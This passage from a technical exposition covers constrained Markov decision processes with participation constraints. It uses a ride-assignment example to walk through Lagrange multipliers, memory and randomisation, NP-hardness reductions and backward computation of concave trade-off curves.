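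The planner can also randomise only at the start, by drawing a deterministic policy and following it to the end. Denardo and colleagues show that $K+1$ deterministic policies are enough, and that the planner can order them so that each differs from the next in a single state. In the driver example with $b = 1/4$, the company would draw "always profitable" with probability 3/4 and "always pleasant" with probability 1/4. These match the action probabilities at J because every driver passes through J once. The two sets of probabilities can differ when a process can return to a state, because the action taken there affects how often the process comes back.

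### The multiplier as a price

Another way to solve the problem is to weight the participant's reward by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda \ge 0$, and add it to the objective. For a given $\lambda$, the planner maximises the expected total of $r(s,a) + \lambda g(s,a)$. This is an ordinary MDP, so the planner can solve it by working backwards. Beutler and Ross, in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, used the multiplier to reduce a problem with long-run averages and one constraint to an unconstrained problem.

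The right price comes from the dual of the linear program:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; W} \; W(s_0) - \lambda b \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(s) \ge r(s,a) + \lambda g(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s') \quad \text{for all } s,a,$$

with $W = 0$ at the terminal state. For a fixed $\lambda$, the smallest $W$ that satisfies these inequalities is the optimal onward value in the priced MDP. Every $\lambda \ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the planner's value, because a policy that meets the constraint earns at least as much in the priced problem, after subtracting $\lambda b$, as it does in the original. The best price gives the lowest bound, which equals the value of the original program.

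In the driver example, the company at J compares 1 for the profitable ride with $\lambda$ for the pleasant one. Working back to the start gives $W(s_0) = \tfrac12 + \max(1, \lambda)$, so with $b = 1/4$ the bound is $\tfrac12 + \max(1,\lambda) - \tfrac{\lambda}{4}$.

| Price $\lambda$ | Best ride at J at this price | Bound on the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | profitable | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | profitable | 1.375 |
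| 1 | either | 1.25 |
| 2 | pleasant | 2.0 |

The lowest bound is 1.25, at a price of 1. This price is also the rate at which tightening the requirement lowers the company's value. For example, raising $b$ from 0.25 to 0.35 lowers it from 1.25 to 1.15. With $b = 0$, every price from 0 to 1 gives the same bound of 1.5, because relaxing the requirement gains the company nothing, while tightening it lowers the company's value by 1 per unit.

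The right multiplier $\lambda$ does not by itself determine the plan. At $\lambda = 1$ both rides are worth the same, so an algorithm for ordinary MDPs may return "always profitable", which gives the driver 0, or "always pleasant", which earns the company only 0.5. The right mixture is also optimal at this $\lambda$, but the combined objective doesn't distinguish it from the other optimal policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adjust. The planner has to choose a policy that is optimal at the right $\lambda$, meets the constraint and, if $\lambda$ is positive, gives the participant no more than $b$.

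This matters for learning methods that adjust the policy and the price in turn. Suppose the company raises the price whenever its current plan gives the driver less than 1/4 and lowers it whenever the plan gives more, in proportion to the gap. The price ends up moving around 1, and the company switches between the two deterministic plans. For the price increases and decreases to cancel, the driver must get 1/4 on average, so the company uses "always pleasant" about a quarter of the time. The average of the plans is the solution, although neither plan is a solution by itself. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* builds on this behaviour by adding the multiplier to the state, so that the policy can respond to changes in the price.

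### Different starting points and discount rates

The best policy under an overall constraint depends on where the process starts. In the driver example, suppose the hard ride has probability $h$ instead of 1/2. The driver's expected total is $\tfrac12 - h + z$, so with $b = 1/4$ the company needs $z = h - \tfrac14$ if $h$ is at least 1/4. It assigns the pleasant ride at J a quarter of the time if $h = 1/2$ and half of the time if $h = 3/4$. As in Haviv's example, the right choice depends on the probabilities in a draw that has already happened.

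Tercan and Ozay show how much the starting distribution can matter, using a simulated pendulum that swings over water. The planner has to hold the pendulum upright while limiting its expected time in the water and the expected energy used. If the pendulum usually starts near the top, it rarely needs much force, so the best policy can use a great deal of force in other positions and still meet the energy limit. From most other starting distributions, this policy exceeds that limit. Across 100 randomly drawn starting distributions, it met the constraints and came within 0.01 of the best value in 33. A policy planned for a uniform starting distribution did so in 51. One planned for starts near the bottom met the constraints more often, but it used force so sparingly that it came within 0.01 of the best value in only one case.

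A planner can often tell without solving the program again whether a new start needs a new solution. The starting point appears only in the dual's objective, so an old $W$ and $\lambda$ still satisfy the inequalities and give an upper bound for the new start. On randomly generated problems, Tercan and Ozay found that this bound typically exceeded the true value by less than 0.3%, even for distant starts. In the driver example, the bound is 1.25 for every $h$ and is exact whenever $h \ge 1/4$.

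The memoryless result also needs both parties to discount at the same rate. If the company is impatient and the driver is patient, the company does best to take its profit early and repay the driver later, even if the driver is in the same place both times. Under different discount factors, one set of visit frequencies can't give both totals, because the same visit is weighted differently for each party. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) proves that the planner still doesn't need the full history. Some optimal policy depends only on the state and the time at first, then follows a fixed deterministic rule from some step onwards. With a fixed horizon, where time is already part of the state, such a policy is memoryless, but the program has to weight each step separately for each party.

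Long-run averages can cause a similar problem if the process can settle in one of several groups of states and never leave it. In this case, according to *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, the optimal policy randomises and may also change over time.

### If the plan has to be deterministic

Some planners can't use a randomised policy. A company may find it hard to explain to customers why their offers were chosen at random, and passengers don't want a self-driving car to change lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

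Zhang and colleagues prove this for participation constraints by encoding the knapsack problem, in which someone picks items with values $v_i$ and sizes $w_i$ to get the most value into a bag of size $C$. With $k$ items, the first step costs the participant $\tfrac{k-1}{k}C$ and leads to one of $k$ states with equal probability. In state $i$, the planner can skip item $i$, which gives the planner 0 and the participant $C$, or take it, which gives them $v_i$ and $C - w_i$. The participant's expected total is then

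$$\frac{1}{k}\Big(C - \sum_{i \text{ taken}} w_i\Big),$$

which is at least 0 exactly when the chosen items fit. The participant never wants to leave after the first step, so the only constraint that matters is the one at the start, and the proof covers overall constraints as well.

The same problem is easy if the planner may randomise. Taking an item with probability 1/2 adds half its value and half its size in expectation, so the planner takes items in order of value per unit of size and randomises only over the last one. The state for that item is the one state in which Feinberg and Shwartz's result allows randomising.

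With two constraints, it can be hard to find any deterministic memoryless policy that meets them, let alone the best one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this using a network of $N$ points, one of which gives a reward of 1 per visit. Together, the constraints require the discounted total reward to equal what a visit every $N$ steps would give. Only a route that passes through every point once before returning achieves this, and deciding whether a network has such a route is NP-complete.

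A planner with one constraint can still get close to the best deterministic policy. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm that meets the cost limit and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best deterministic value, settling a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. With $T$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$ in size, its running time is

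$$O\big(T^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3 / \varepsilon^3\big).$$

This bound is polynomial if $r_{\max}$ is, but doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128. A second version guarantees a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best value when all rewards are positive, and its running time grows only logarithmically with the reward range.

The algorithm swaps the objective and the constraint, so it minimises the cost of reaching a demanded reward $v$ and adds $v$ to the state. When it chooses an action, it also assigns a demand $v_{s'}$ to each possible next state $s'$, subject to $r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v_{s'} \ge v$. Choosing these demands is a kind of knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid.

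The resulting policies can depend on the history through the demand, which can be valuable. In the driver example with $b = 1/4$, a deterministic plan without memory has to assign the pleasant ride to everyone and earns 0.5. With memory, the company can assign it only to drivers who came from E, or only to those from H, and either plan has calculated earnings of 1.0. Memory adds nothing for a planner who can randomise, but a company that can't randomise can base its assignments on the random first draw instead.

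### Checking for exits

A plan from the linear program satisfies the constraint at the start, but the program doesn't ensure that the participant will want to stay after that. Under a memoryless policy, the onward value depends only on the current state, so each state needs only one number, regardless of the history. The planner computes these numbers backwards from the last state, using 0 for any state where the participant would leave.

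Let $\widehat V_g$ and $\widehat V_r$ be the two parties' onward values when the participant is free to leave, both 0 at the terminal state. For each earlier state, the planner first computes what staying is worth to the participant:

$$u(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, g(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\widehat V_g(s') \Big].$$

If $u(s)$ is negative, the participant leaves at $s$, and both onward values there are 0. Otherwise the participant stays, $\widehat V_g(s) = u(s)$, and

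$$\widehat V_r(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\widehat V_r(s') \Big].$$

The next table gives the results for both solutions of the driver example.

| State | Driver, $b = 0$ | Company, $b = 0$ | Driver, $b = 1/4$ | Company, $b = 1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| H | −1/2, leaves | 0 | −1/4, leaves | 0 |
| E | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Start | 1/4 | 0.5 | 3/8 | 0.375 |

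The driver leaves at H under both plans. The higher requirement lowers the company's value from 0.5 to 0.375. The company now assigns some pleasant rides at J, but only drivers who had the easy ride reach J, and they would have stayed anyway.

Putting in the zeros during the pass matters because a later exit affects earlier decisions. Suppose a first ride is worth 1 to the driver and a second is worth −3. If the planner assumed that the driver stays to the end, the onward value before the first ride would be −2, and the planner would wrongly predict that the driver refuses it. In fact, the driver takes the first ride and then leaves, for a total of 1. The simpler calculation without the zeros is enough to check whether the policy is feasible, because it gives a negative value somewhere exactly when the participant leaves somewhere.

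If the participant can also leave after seeing which action the planner has drawn, the planner checks the term in square brackets separately for each action instead of checking its average. At J, the two rides are worth 0 and 1 to the driver, so the results don't change.

With $b = 0$, the check can also prove that a plan is optimal. If the program's plan produces no exits, no other plan that keeps the participant can do better, because the participation constraint is stricter than the overall constraint. If there are exits, the best value lies between the plan's value with exits, which the planner can secure with the "end" action, and the program's value. In the driver example, this range is 0.5 to 1.5, and the true value is 1.25.

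If the company repeats the check while gradually raising $b$, its value falls at first. When $0 \le b < 1/2$, the driver leaves at H and the company's value is $(1-b)/2$, which falls from 0.5 towards 0.25 as $b$ rises. At $b = 1/2$, the driver at H is just willing to stay, and the company's value jumps to 1.0.

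## Why plans without memory fall short

Raising $b$ eventually brings the company's earnings to 1.0, but the best plan earns 1.25. No value of $b$ or extra constraint can close this gap, because the linear program uses only state-action frequencies, which don't determine whether the driver stays.

For $b = 1/4$, the program's solution is the uniform plan, which assigns the pleasant ride at J with probability 1/4 whichever ride came first. The targeted plan, the best one that keeps the driver, assigns it with probability 1/2 after H and never after E. Both plans have the same frequencies and expected totals, but the driver stays at H only under the targeted plan.

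Any condition on the frequencies, linear or not, therefore allows both plans or forbids both. If it allows them, the program may return the uniform plan, under which the driver leaves at H. If it forbids them, the company loses its best plan. So adding rows to the program cannot express the participation constraint.

The company can still keep the driver under a memoryless plan by adding a row that requires the pleasant ride at J at least as often as the profitable one. This ensures a repayment of 1/2 after H, and the best plan is then worth 1.0. But the company needs this row only if it goes ahead with the hard ride. If it chooses "end" at H, the row only costs it money. In a larger problem, many routes may lead to the same state, each with a condition that applies only if the plan uses that route, and a linear program cannot express such conditional requirements.

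Splitting state J does work. One copy is for drivers who came from H and the other is for drivers who came from E, with $z_H$ and $z_E$ the frequencies of the pleasant ride in each. The probability of reaching H times the driver's onward value there is $\tfrac12 \cdot (-\tfrac12) + z_H$, so the participation constraint at H becomes the linear inequality $z_H \ge \tfrac14$. The company's total is $1.5 - z_H - z_E$, and the solution is the targeted plan, worth 1.25.

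The same method works for any problem if every history gets its own copy of the state it ends in, but this can require too many copies. A process with thirty successive draws, each with two outcomes, has over a billion histories, and the program needs variables and a row for each.

### How much memory and randomising are worth

Memory and randomising were each worth 0.25 in the driver example, but either can account for everything the planner earns, and Zhang and colleagues give an example of each. In their randomising example, the planner chooses once between two actions. The best policy picks each with probability 1/2 and earns 1/2, while the best deterministic policy earns 0. The earlier choice between a last ride worth −1 to the driver and one worth 1 gives the same values, as long as the driver must accept before the ride is drawn.

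In the example about memory, the process moves to one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a shared state where the planner makes its only choice. The best policy earns 1/2 by choosing differently depending on the earlier state, while the best memoryless policy earns 0. These values arise when one early state gives the participant a reward of −1, the other gives 0, and the planner can either take 1 for itself or give 1 to the participant in the shared state. A participant who has come through the −1 state must receive the 1 for certain, so a memoryless planner has to give it in every case. A fair coin flip in the shared state would leave the participant with an onward value of −1/2 in the −1 state.

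Gan and Mandal get the same effect from limits that differ between states. Their process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and both lead to $s_3$. There, action $b$ has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while action $a$ has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The onward cost may be at most 1 from $s_2$ and $s_3$, but it must be 0 from $s_1$. A memoryless policy can never use $b$, because any probability of choosing it would break the limit at $s_1$, so it earns 0. A policy with memory can earn $\gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by using $b$ only after $s_2$. Keeping track of time would not help, since the process always reaches $s_3$ at the same step.

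In both examples about memory, the memoryless planner earns nothing only because it has to continue. With an "end" action, it could stop in the costly state or at $s_1$ without losing anything, and collect the full value from the other half of the runs. Even so, memory can still be valuable when "end" is available.

Suppose there are $k$ equally likely first rides, none of which earns the company anything. Ride $i$ costs the driver $1 - \tfrac1i$, and all of them lead to J, with the same two last rides as before. A company with memory repays each driver exactly, keeps $\tfrac1i$ on average after ride $i$, and expects

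$$\frac1k\Big(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k\Big).$$

Without memory, the company has to assign the pleasant ride with the same probability $q$ to everyone, like a shop that has to charge every customer the same price. Drivers stay only if their ride costs at most $q$, which means $i \le 1/(1-q)$. The company earns $1-q$ from each of these rides, so its total is at most $1/k$. Memory therefore multiplies its earnings by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$. This factor is about 2.1 for four rides and 5.2 for a hundred, and it grows without limit as the number of rides increases.

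Memory also helps when another party chooses the actions. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender who has private information and recommends actions to a receiver who plans ahead. A receiver who had a good alternative earlier needs a larger later reward to make following the advice worthwhile than one who didn't. A memoryless sender can't tell these receivers apart once they reach the same state. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) considers a principal who pays for outcomes and can't see the agent's actions. With memory, the principal can threaten to withhold later payments from an agent who reaches a state by the wrong route.

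All of this depends on commitment. Bollini and colleagues point out that memoryless policies suffice in models where the principal must choose the best contract afresh at every step, because those models rule out threats. Repayment needs commitment too, because a driver who expected the company not to repay would leave at H.

### Two hardness results

Besides these losses, a memoryless or deterministic policy can be much harder to find. A planner might still accept the losses because such a policy is easier to write down and explain.

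For deterministic policies, the difficulty comes from the knapsack problem, which the previous section encoded as a planning problem with one state per item. For example, a bag of size 10 could have three items to choose from: one of size 6 and value 9, and two of size 5 and value 7 each. In the planning version, the participant loses 20/3 in the first step, which leads to each item's state with probability 1/3. Skipping an item gives the participant 10, and taking it gives 10 minus its size.

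The large item has the most value per unit of size, but taking it with a small one uses 11 units of size and lowers the participant's expected total to −1/3. The best deterministic policy therefore takes the two small items and earns 14/3, or about 4.67. A planner who can randomise earns about 4.87 by taking the large item and adding one small item with probability 4/5. A planner who can't randomise has to consider how all the other items fit together before deciding whether to take one, and no known method avoids this in every case.

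Memory makes no difference here, because only one history leads to each item's state, so the difficulty comes entirely from the ban on randomising. This hardness is fairly mild. Knapsack problems with large numbers are hard to solve exactly, but good approximations are easy to compute, and McMahan's approximation algorithm for deterministic policies under an overall constraint uses this fact.

Planning with memoryless policies is harder, even when they may randomise. Gan and Mandal prove this with a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_4$", each made of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The reduction uses the gap version, in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or no assignment satisfies more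 than a fraction $\beta$ of them. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard for any fixed $\beta$ between 7/8 and 1.

Leaving out the discounting, the construction works as follows:

1. The process moves from the start to one of the clauses, each with equal probability.
2. The planner picks one of the clause's three literals, or ends the process.
3. The process passes through the literal to its variable. A positive literal, such as $x_1$, gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 on the way. A negated literal gives nothing and costs nothing.
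4. At variable $x_i$, the planner takes another reward of 1 at a cost of 1 with probability $q_i$, and otherwise takes nothing. Then the process ends.

The only limit that matters is that the onward cost from a positive literal must not exceed 1. The reward always equals the cost, so each literal has the following onward value:

| Literal | If $q_i = 0$ | If $q_i = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_i$ | 1 | 2, over the limit |
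| not $x_i$ | 0 | 1 |

Choosing $q_i = 0$ therefore amounts to making $x_i$ true, and choosing $q_i = 1$ to making it false. Picking a true literal yields exactly 1, while picking a false one yields nothing or is not allowed. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the planner can pick a true literal in each clause and earn 1 in total.

Randomising at the variables and breaking the limits slightly don't help much. Suppose the planner may exceed each limit by a small amount $\eta$. Call $x_i$ true if $q_i \le \eta$ and false otherwise. The planner then can't use the positive literal of a false variable, and the negated literal of a true variable earns at most $\eta$. A clause that this assignment satisfies earns at most $1+\eta$, and any other clause earns at most $\eta$. If no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $\beta$ of the clauses, the total is at most

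$$\beta(1+\eta) + (1-\beta)\eta = \beta + \eta.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.05$, for example, the best value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.95 otherwise. An algorithm that always came within 0.02 of the best memoryless policy's value, and exceeded no limit by more than 0.05, could determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is therefore NP-hard. The result also holds for participation constraints, since the planner can build state-specific limits into the participant's rewards.

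A planner with memory can ignore the formula. It takes nothing at a variable after a positive literal and takes the extra 1 after a negated literal. Every literal then yields 1 within the limit, so the total is 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, and no policy that meets the limits can do better.

The same contrast holds for persuasion and contracts. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that a memoryless sender's problem is NP-hard to approximate within some constant factor, even if the receiver is allowed a small gain from ignoring the advice. Bollini and colleagues prove a similar result for memoryless contracts. Both papers give polynomial-time approximation algorithms for policies with memory.

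### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Some instances of an NP-hard problem can be easy. The best memoryless plan in the driver example takes only a few lines to find, and a company whose routes rarely meet may never encounter the tangled cases the proof relies on.

The 3-SAT reduction rules out only fairly accurate approximations. It leaves open whether some fast algorithm always finds a memoryless policy worth at least half as much as the best one, since the two cases it separates differ by less than 1/8.

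Nor does NP-hardness determine how long the hard cases take. Until recently, researchers often answered that question with the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$. In October 2026, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm's running time is

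$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation.

The reduction from 3-SAT therefore no longer gives a reason to expect that memoryless planning takes fully exponential time. It still rules out polynomial time if P ≠ NP, because the new 3-SAT algorithm's running time is far above any polynomial. The reduction turns formulas into planning problems, not the reverse, so a faster algorithm for formulas doesn't automatically give a faster one for planning. The new algorithm doesn't speed up Subset Sum, a special case of knapsack in which each item's value equals its size, and the best known methods for that problem still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

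This has no practical effect for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the OpenAI algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

Finally, both hardness results are about restricted classes of policies. They don't apply to a planner who may use memory and randomise.

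### Why the larger class is easier to search

A memoryless policy is a history-dependent policy that ignores the history, so allowing memory can't make the best plan worse. But it usually makes the best plan harder to find, because there are so many more plans to consider. When the planner can't see the current state, for example, finding the best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is worse than NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues call it "highly counterintuitive" that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for participation constraints.

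The size of a class is a poor guide to how hard it is to search, though. Allowing fractions of items in the knapsack problem also adds possible solutions, but it makes the problem easy. The difficulty depends on the structure of the set of possible solutions, and here memory and randomising each remove an obstacle.

Memory lets the planner decide separately what follows each history. Drivers from H and drivers from E both arrive at J, but the company can plan for one group without restricting its plan for the other. The 3-SAT construction is hard only because a memoryless planner has to use the same $q_i$ for every clause that contains $x_i$ or its negation, a restriction that memory removes.

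Randomising lets the planner mix plans. Suppose the participant would stay under either plan A or plan B. The planner flips a coin at the start, remembers the result and follows the plan it picked. After any later history, the participant's onward value is at least 0 under either plan. A participant who doesn't know how the coin landed faces a weighted average of the two values, which is also at least 0. The mixture is therefore feasible, and it gives each party the average of what A and B give. The same argument works from any state onwards and for any weights on the two plans.

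The pairs of values that feasible plans can give the two parties therefore form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. *Planning with Participation Constraints* relies on this property, and Gan and Mandal use it for their onward constraint.

Memoryless plans lack it, as the earlier example with $k = 2$ shows. Half of the drivers get a first ride that costs them nothing, and the other half get one that costs them 1/2. Consider two feasible memoryless plans:

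- Plan A ends the process for drivers with the costly ride and assigns everyone else the profitable ride at J. The company gets 1/2 and the driver 0.
- Plan B keeps everyone and flips a fair coin at J between the profitable and the pleasant ride. The company gets 1/2 and the driver 1/4.

If the company flips a fair coin to choose between A and B and remembers the result, it gets 1/2 and the driver gets 1/8. A memoryless plan with the same frequencies goes ahead with the costly ride half the time and assigns the pleasant ride to a third of the drivers who reach J. A repayment of 1/3 doesn't cover a cost of 1/2, so drivers with the costly ride leave. The best feasible memoryless plan that gives the driver 1/8 earns the company only 3/8. Memoryless plans can therefore achieve the payoffs of A and B but not their average.

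Convexity makes the search easier because the planner can improve a plan in small steps without getting stuck. If a better point exists, the whole line towards it lies in the set, so some small step in that direction improves the plan. A memoryless planner may have to pass through worse plans before reaching a better one. In the driver example, as the company raised $b$, its value fell towards 0.25 before jumping to 1.0.

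Memory without randomising removes only one of the two obstacles. A deterministic planner can still treat each history separately, but it can't mix, so it can reach only isolated values. Choosing the demands in McMahan's algorithm is therefore a knapsack problem, even for a single step of the backward calculation. If the planner can mix, it can also reach the values in between, so it can raise demands gradually, starting where each unit costs least.

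*Planning with Participation Constraints* notes that writing out an optimal policy, or even a near-optimal one, can take exponential space, because the policy may need a separate instruction for each history. But only one history occurs in any run, so the planner doesn't need the full policy. It can instead compute the next action in polynomial time from the history so far.

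## Computing trade-off curves backwards from the end

In an ordinary MDP, a planner working backwards needs only one number for each state, the best value from there. With participation constraints, one number isn't enough, because the planner's choice in a state also depends on what it owes the participant for earlier steps. Suppose a ride that leads to J costs the driver $d$, between 0 and 1, and earns the company nothing. The company has to repay $d$ at J, so it can keep only $1-d$ there. To plan for any $d$, it needs to know its best value at J for every amount it might owe.

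The trade-off curve of a state $s$ is the function $f_s$, where $f_s(x)$ is the planner's best onward value if the participant's onward value is exactly $x$ and the participation constraint holds at every later step. In general, no smaller summary of the state is sufficient for planning. Ling, Kolter and Fang (2022), in *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games*, show this for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. They vary what the follower can get by leaving just before a given state, and the leader's best value in each version is a different point on that state's curve. A summary that is sufficient to solve every version must therefore determine the whole curve.

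The curves are concave because the planner can mix feasible plans. They also consist of straight pieces, so the planner only has to store the endpoints of those pieces.

### The algorithm

*Planning with Participation Constraints* computes the curves in reverse order, so that the curves of all later states are ready when the planner reaches state $s$:

1. At the terminal state, the curve is the single point $(0,0)$.
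2. For each action $a$ in $s$, merge the curves of the possible next states into one curve for what follows the action.
3. Shift this curve by the immediate rewards, $g(s,a)$ to the right and $r(s,a)$ upwards.
4. Take the upper concave envelope of the shifted curves for all actions, which is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above all of them. The planner can reach any point on it by randomising between actions.
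5. Cut away the part where the participant's value is negative.

The highest point on the initial state's curve gives the planner's best value.

Most of the work is in the second step. If the participant is to get $u$ in expectation after action $a$, the planner has to divide this among the next states. The merged curve gives the value of the best division:

$$g_{s,a}(u) = \max \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, f_{s'}(u_{s'}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, u_{s'} = u.$$

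The planner starts at the left end of every curve, where the participant gets as little as possible. It then raises the participant's value one piece at a time, always using the remaining piece with the largest slope. This is the piece that rises fastest or, if all of them fall, the one that falls most slowly. Weighting a piece by its state's probability $p$ multiplies both its width and height by $p$, so its slope stays the same.

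Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 1/4 and to state B with probability 3/4. A's curve runs from $(0,4)$ through $(2,3)$ to $(3,1)$, with slopes of −1/2 and −2. B's curve runs from $(0,2)$ to $(1,1)$, with a slope of −1.

| Piece added | Slope | Width after scaling | Merged curve reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (left ends) | | | (0, 2.5) |
| first piece of A | −1/2 | 0.5 | (0.5, 2.25) |
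| the piece of B | −1 | 0.75 | (1.25, 1.5) |
| second piece of A | −2 | 0.25 | (1.5, 1) |

The planner gives the participant an expected value of 1 by promising 2 in state A and 2/3 in state B, and gets 1.75. Promising 1 in both states would leave the planner with only 1.625, because raising the participant's value initially reduces the planner's payoff less in A than in B.

No other division with the same total does better. Switching to one means replacing part of a used piece with part of an unused piece. Every used piece has a slope at least as large as every unused piece, so the switch can't gain anything. This argument needs concave curves, since otherwise a steeper piece could be available only after using a shallower one.

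Similar methods already existed for game trees. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm for games in which the follower also chooses actions. The cut is therefore at the payoff the follower could get by disobeying the leader's recommendation and being punished for it, rather than at 0. At chance moves, the algorithm merges the sets of possible payoffs in the same way, in time proportional to the number of turning points.

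The planner imposes the participation constraint only by cutting the curve at 0. Because this cut comes after the envelope, the planner can randomise between an action that is bad for the participant and one that is good, as long as the participant's average payoff is at least 0. If the participant can also leave after seeing the drawn action, the planner has to cut each action's curve at 0 before taking the envelope.

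### The driver example

With the driver's value listed first, the profitable ride at J gives the point $(0,1)$ and the pleasant ride gives $(1,0)$. The envelope is the line between them, $1-x$ for $x$ from 0 to 1. The driver's value is never negative on this line, so no part of it is cut.

The hard ride always leads to J, so merging doesn't change J's curve. Shifting it by the ride's rewards of −1/2 for the driver and 1 for the company gives a line from $(-\tfrac12, 2)$ to $(\tfrac12, 1)$. The cut removes the left half, so H's curve begins at $(0, 1.5)$. The easy ride shifts the curve 1/2 to the right, which gives a line from $(\tfrac12, 1)$ to $(\tfrac32, 0)$.

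The start leads to H and E with equal probability and has no rewards of its own. The left end of its curve is halfway between the left ends at H and E:

$$\tfrac12\,(0,\,1.5) + \tfrac12\,(\tfrac12,\,1) = (\tfrac14,\,1.25).$$

Every piece has a slope of −1, so the merged curve is a single line from there to $(1, \tfrac12)$.

| State | Curve before the cut | Curve after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| J | $1-x$ on $[0, 1]$ | the same |
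| H | $1.5-u$ on $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ | $1.5-u$ on $[0, \tfrac12]$ |
| E | $1.5-u$ on $[\tfrac12, \tfrac32]$ | the same |
| Start | $1.5-u$ on $[\tfrac14, 1]$ | the same |

The highest point on the start's curve is 1.25, the value found earlier by hand.

If the company skips the cut at H, the left end of the start's curve is $\tfrac12(-\tfrac12, 2) + \tfrac12(\tfrac12, 1) = (0, 1.5)$, and the company's best value is 1.5. The driver's right to leave therefore lowers that value by 0.25. The cut removes a stretch of width 1/2 from H's curve. Half of all drivers come through H, so the start's curve loses a stretch of width 1/4, along which the company would have gained 1 per unit. The uncut curve, $1.5-u$ on $[0,1]$, is the same curve found earlier with the linear program by varying the overall requirement $b$.

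The table leaves out the "end" action, which adds the point $(0,0)$ in every state. At J and H this point lies below the curve. At E it adds a rising piece from $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,1)$, and the start's curve also gains rising pieces on its left. The company never needs these rising pieces, because the upper end of each one gives both sides more than any other point on it. Ling and colleagues ignore the rising parts of their curves for the same reason.

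### How the number of pieces grows

Each of the four curves in the driver example has one piece, but curves in larger problems can have far more. A merged curve can have as many pieces as all the successors' curves combined, and the envelope can include pieces from every action. If each state has at most $m_0$ actions, a state's curve can have up to $m_0$ times as many pieces as the curves of all later states combined. *Planning with Participation Constraints* bounds the algorithm's running time by $n(2m_0)^n$ for $n$ states, which is exponential in $n$.

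This growth is not a problem in a game tree, because Bošanský and colleagues' curves never have more turning points than there are endings below the current position, and the tree already contains all of these endings. An MDP can be much smaller than the tree of its histories, because many histories share a state, so the same bound can be much larger than the MDP.

An extension of the driver example shows that exponential growth can happen. Each level $k$ has two states, $A_k$ and $B_k$. State $A_1$ is J, and $B_1$ offers a single ride worth 1/2 to the driver and 3/4 to the company. In $A_{k+1}$, one level further from the end, the company chooses whether to go to $A_k$ or $B_k$. In $B_{k+1}$, the company earns a bonus of $1/4^{k+1}$, and the next state is $A_k$ or $B_k$ with equal probability.

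The curve of $A_1$ is the line from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and the curve of $B_1$ is the point $(\tfrac12, \tfrac34)$, which lies above this line. The envelope at $A_2$ therefore bends at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac34)$ and has two pieces. Merging at $B_2$ gives a line from $(\tfrac14, \tfrac78)$ to $(\tfrac34, \tfrac38)$, and the bonus of $\tfrac{1}{16}$ raises the heights of its ends to $\tfrac{15}{16}$ and $\tfrac{7}{16}$. Both ends then lie above the curve of $A_2$, so the envelope at $A_3$ has four pieces.

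| State | Pieces | Turning points at $x =$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 1 | 0, 1 |
| $A_2$ | 2 | 0, 1/2, 1 |
| $A_3$ | 4 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 |
| $A_4$ | 8 | every multiple of 1/8 from 0 to 1 |

All the turning points lie on the parabola $1-x^2$. At each level, the coin flip produces points halfway between neighbouring turning points, and the bonus lifts them onto the parabola. This doubles the number of pieces, so $A_{31}$ has over a billion, even though the problem has only about sixty states.

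The second paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm that avoids this growth by never constructing the whole curves. The algorithm in the first paper instead simplifies the curves as it runs.

### Rounding to horizontal lines

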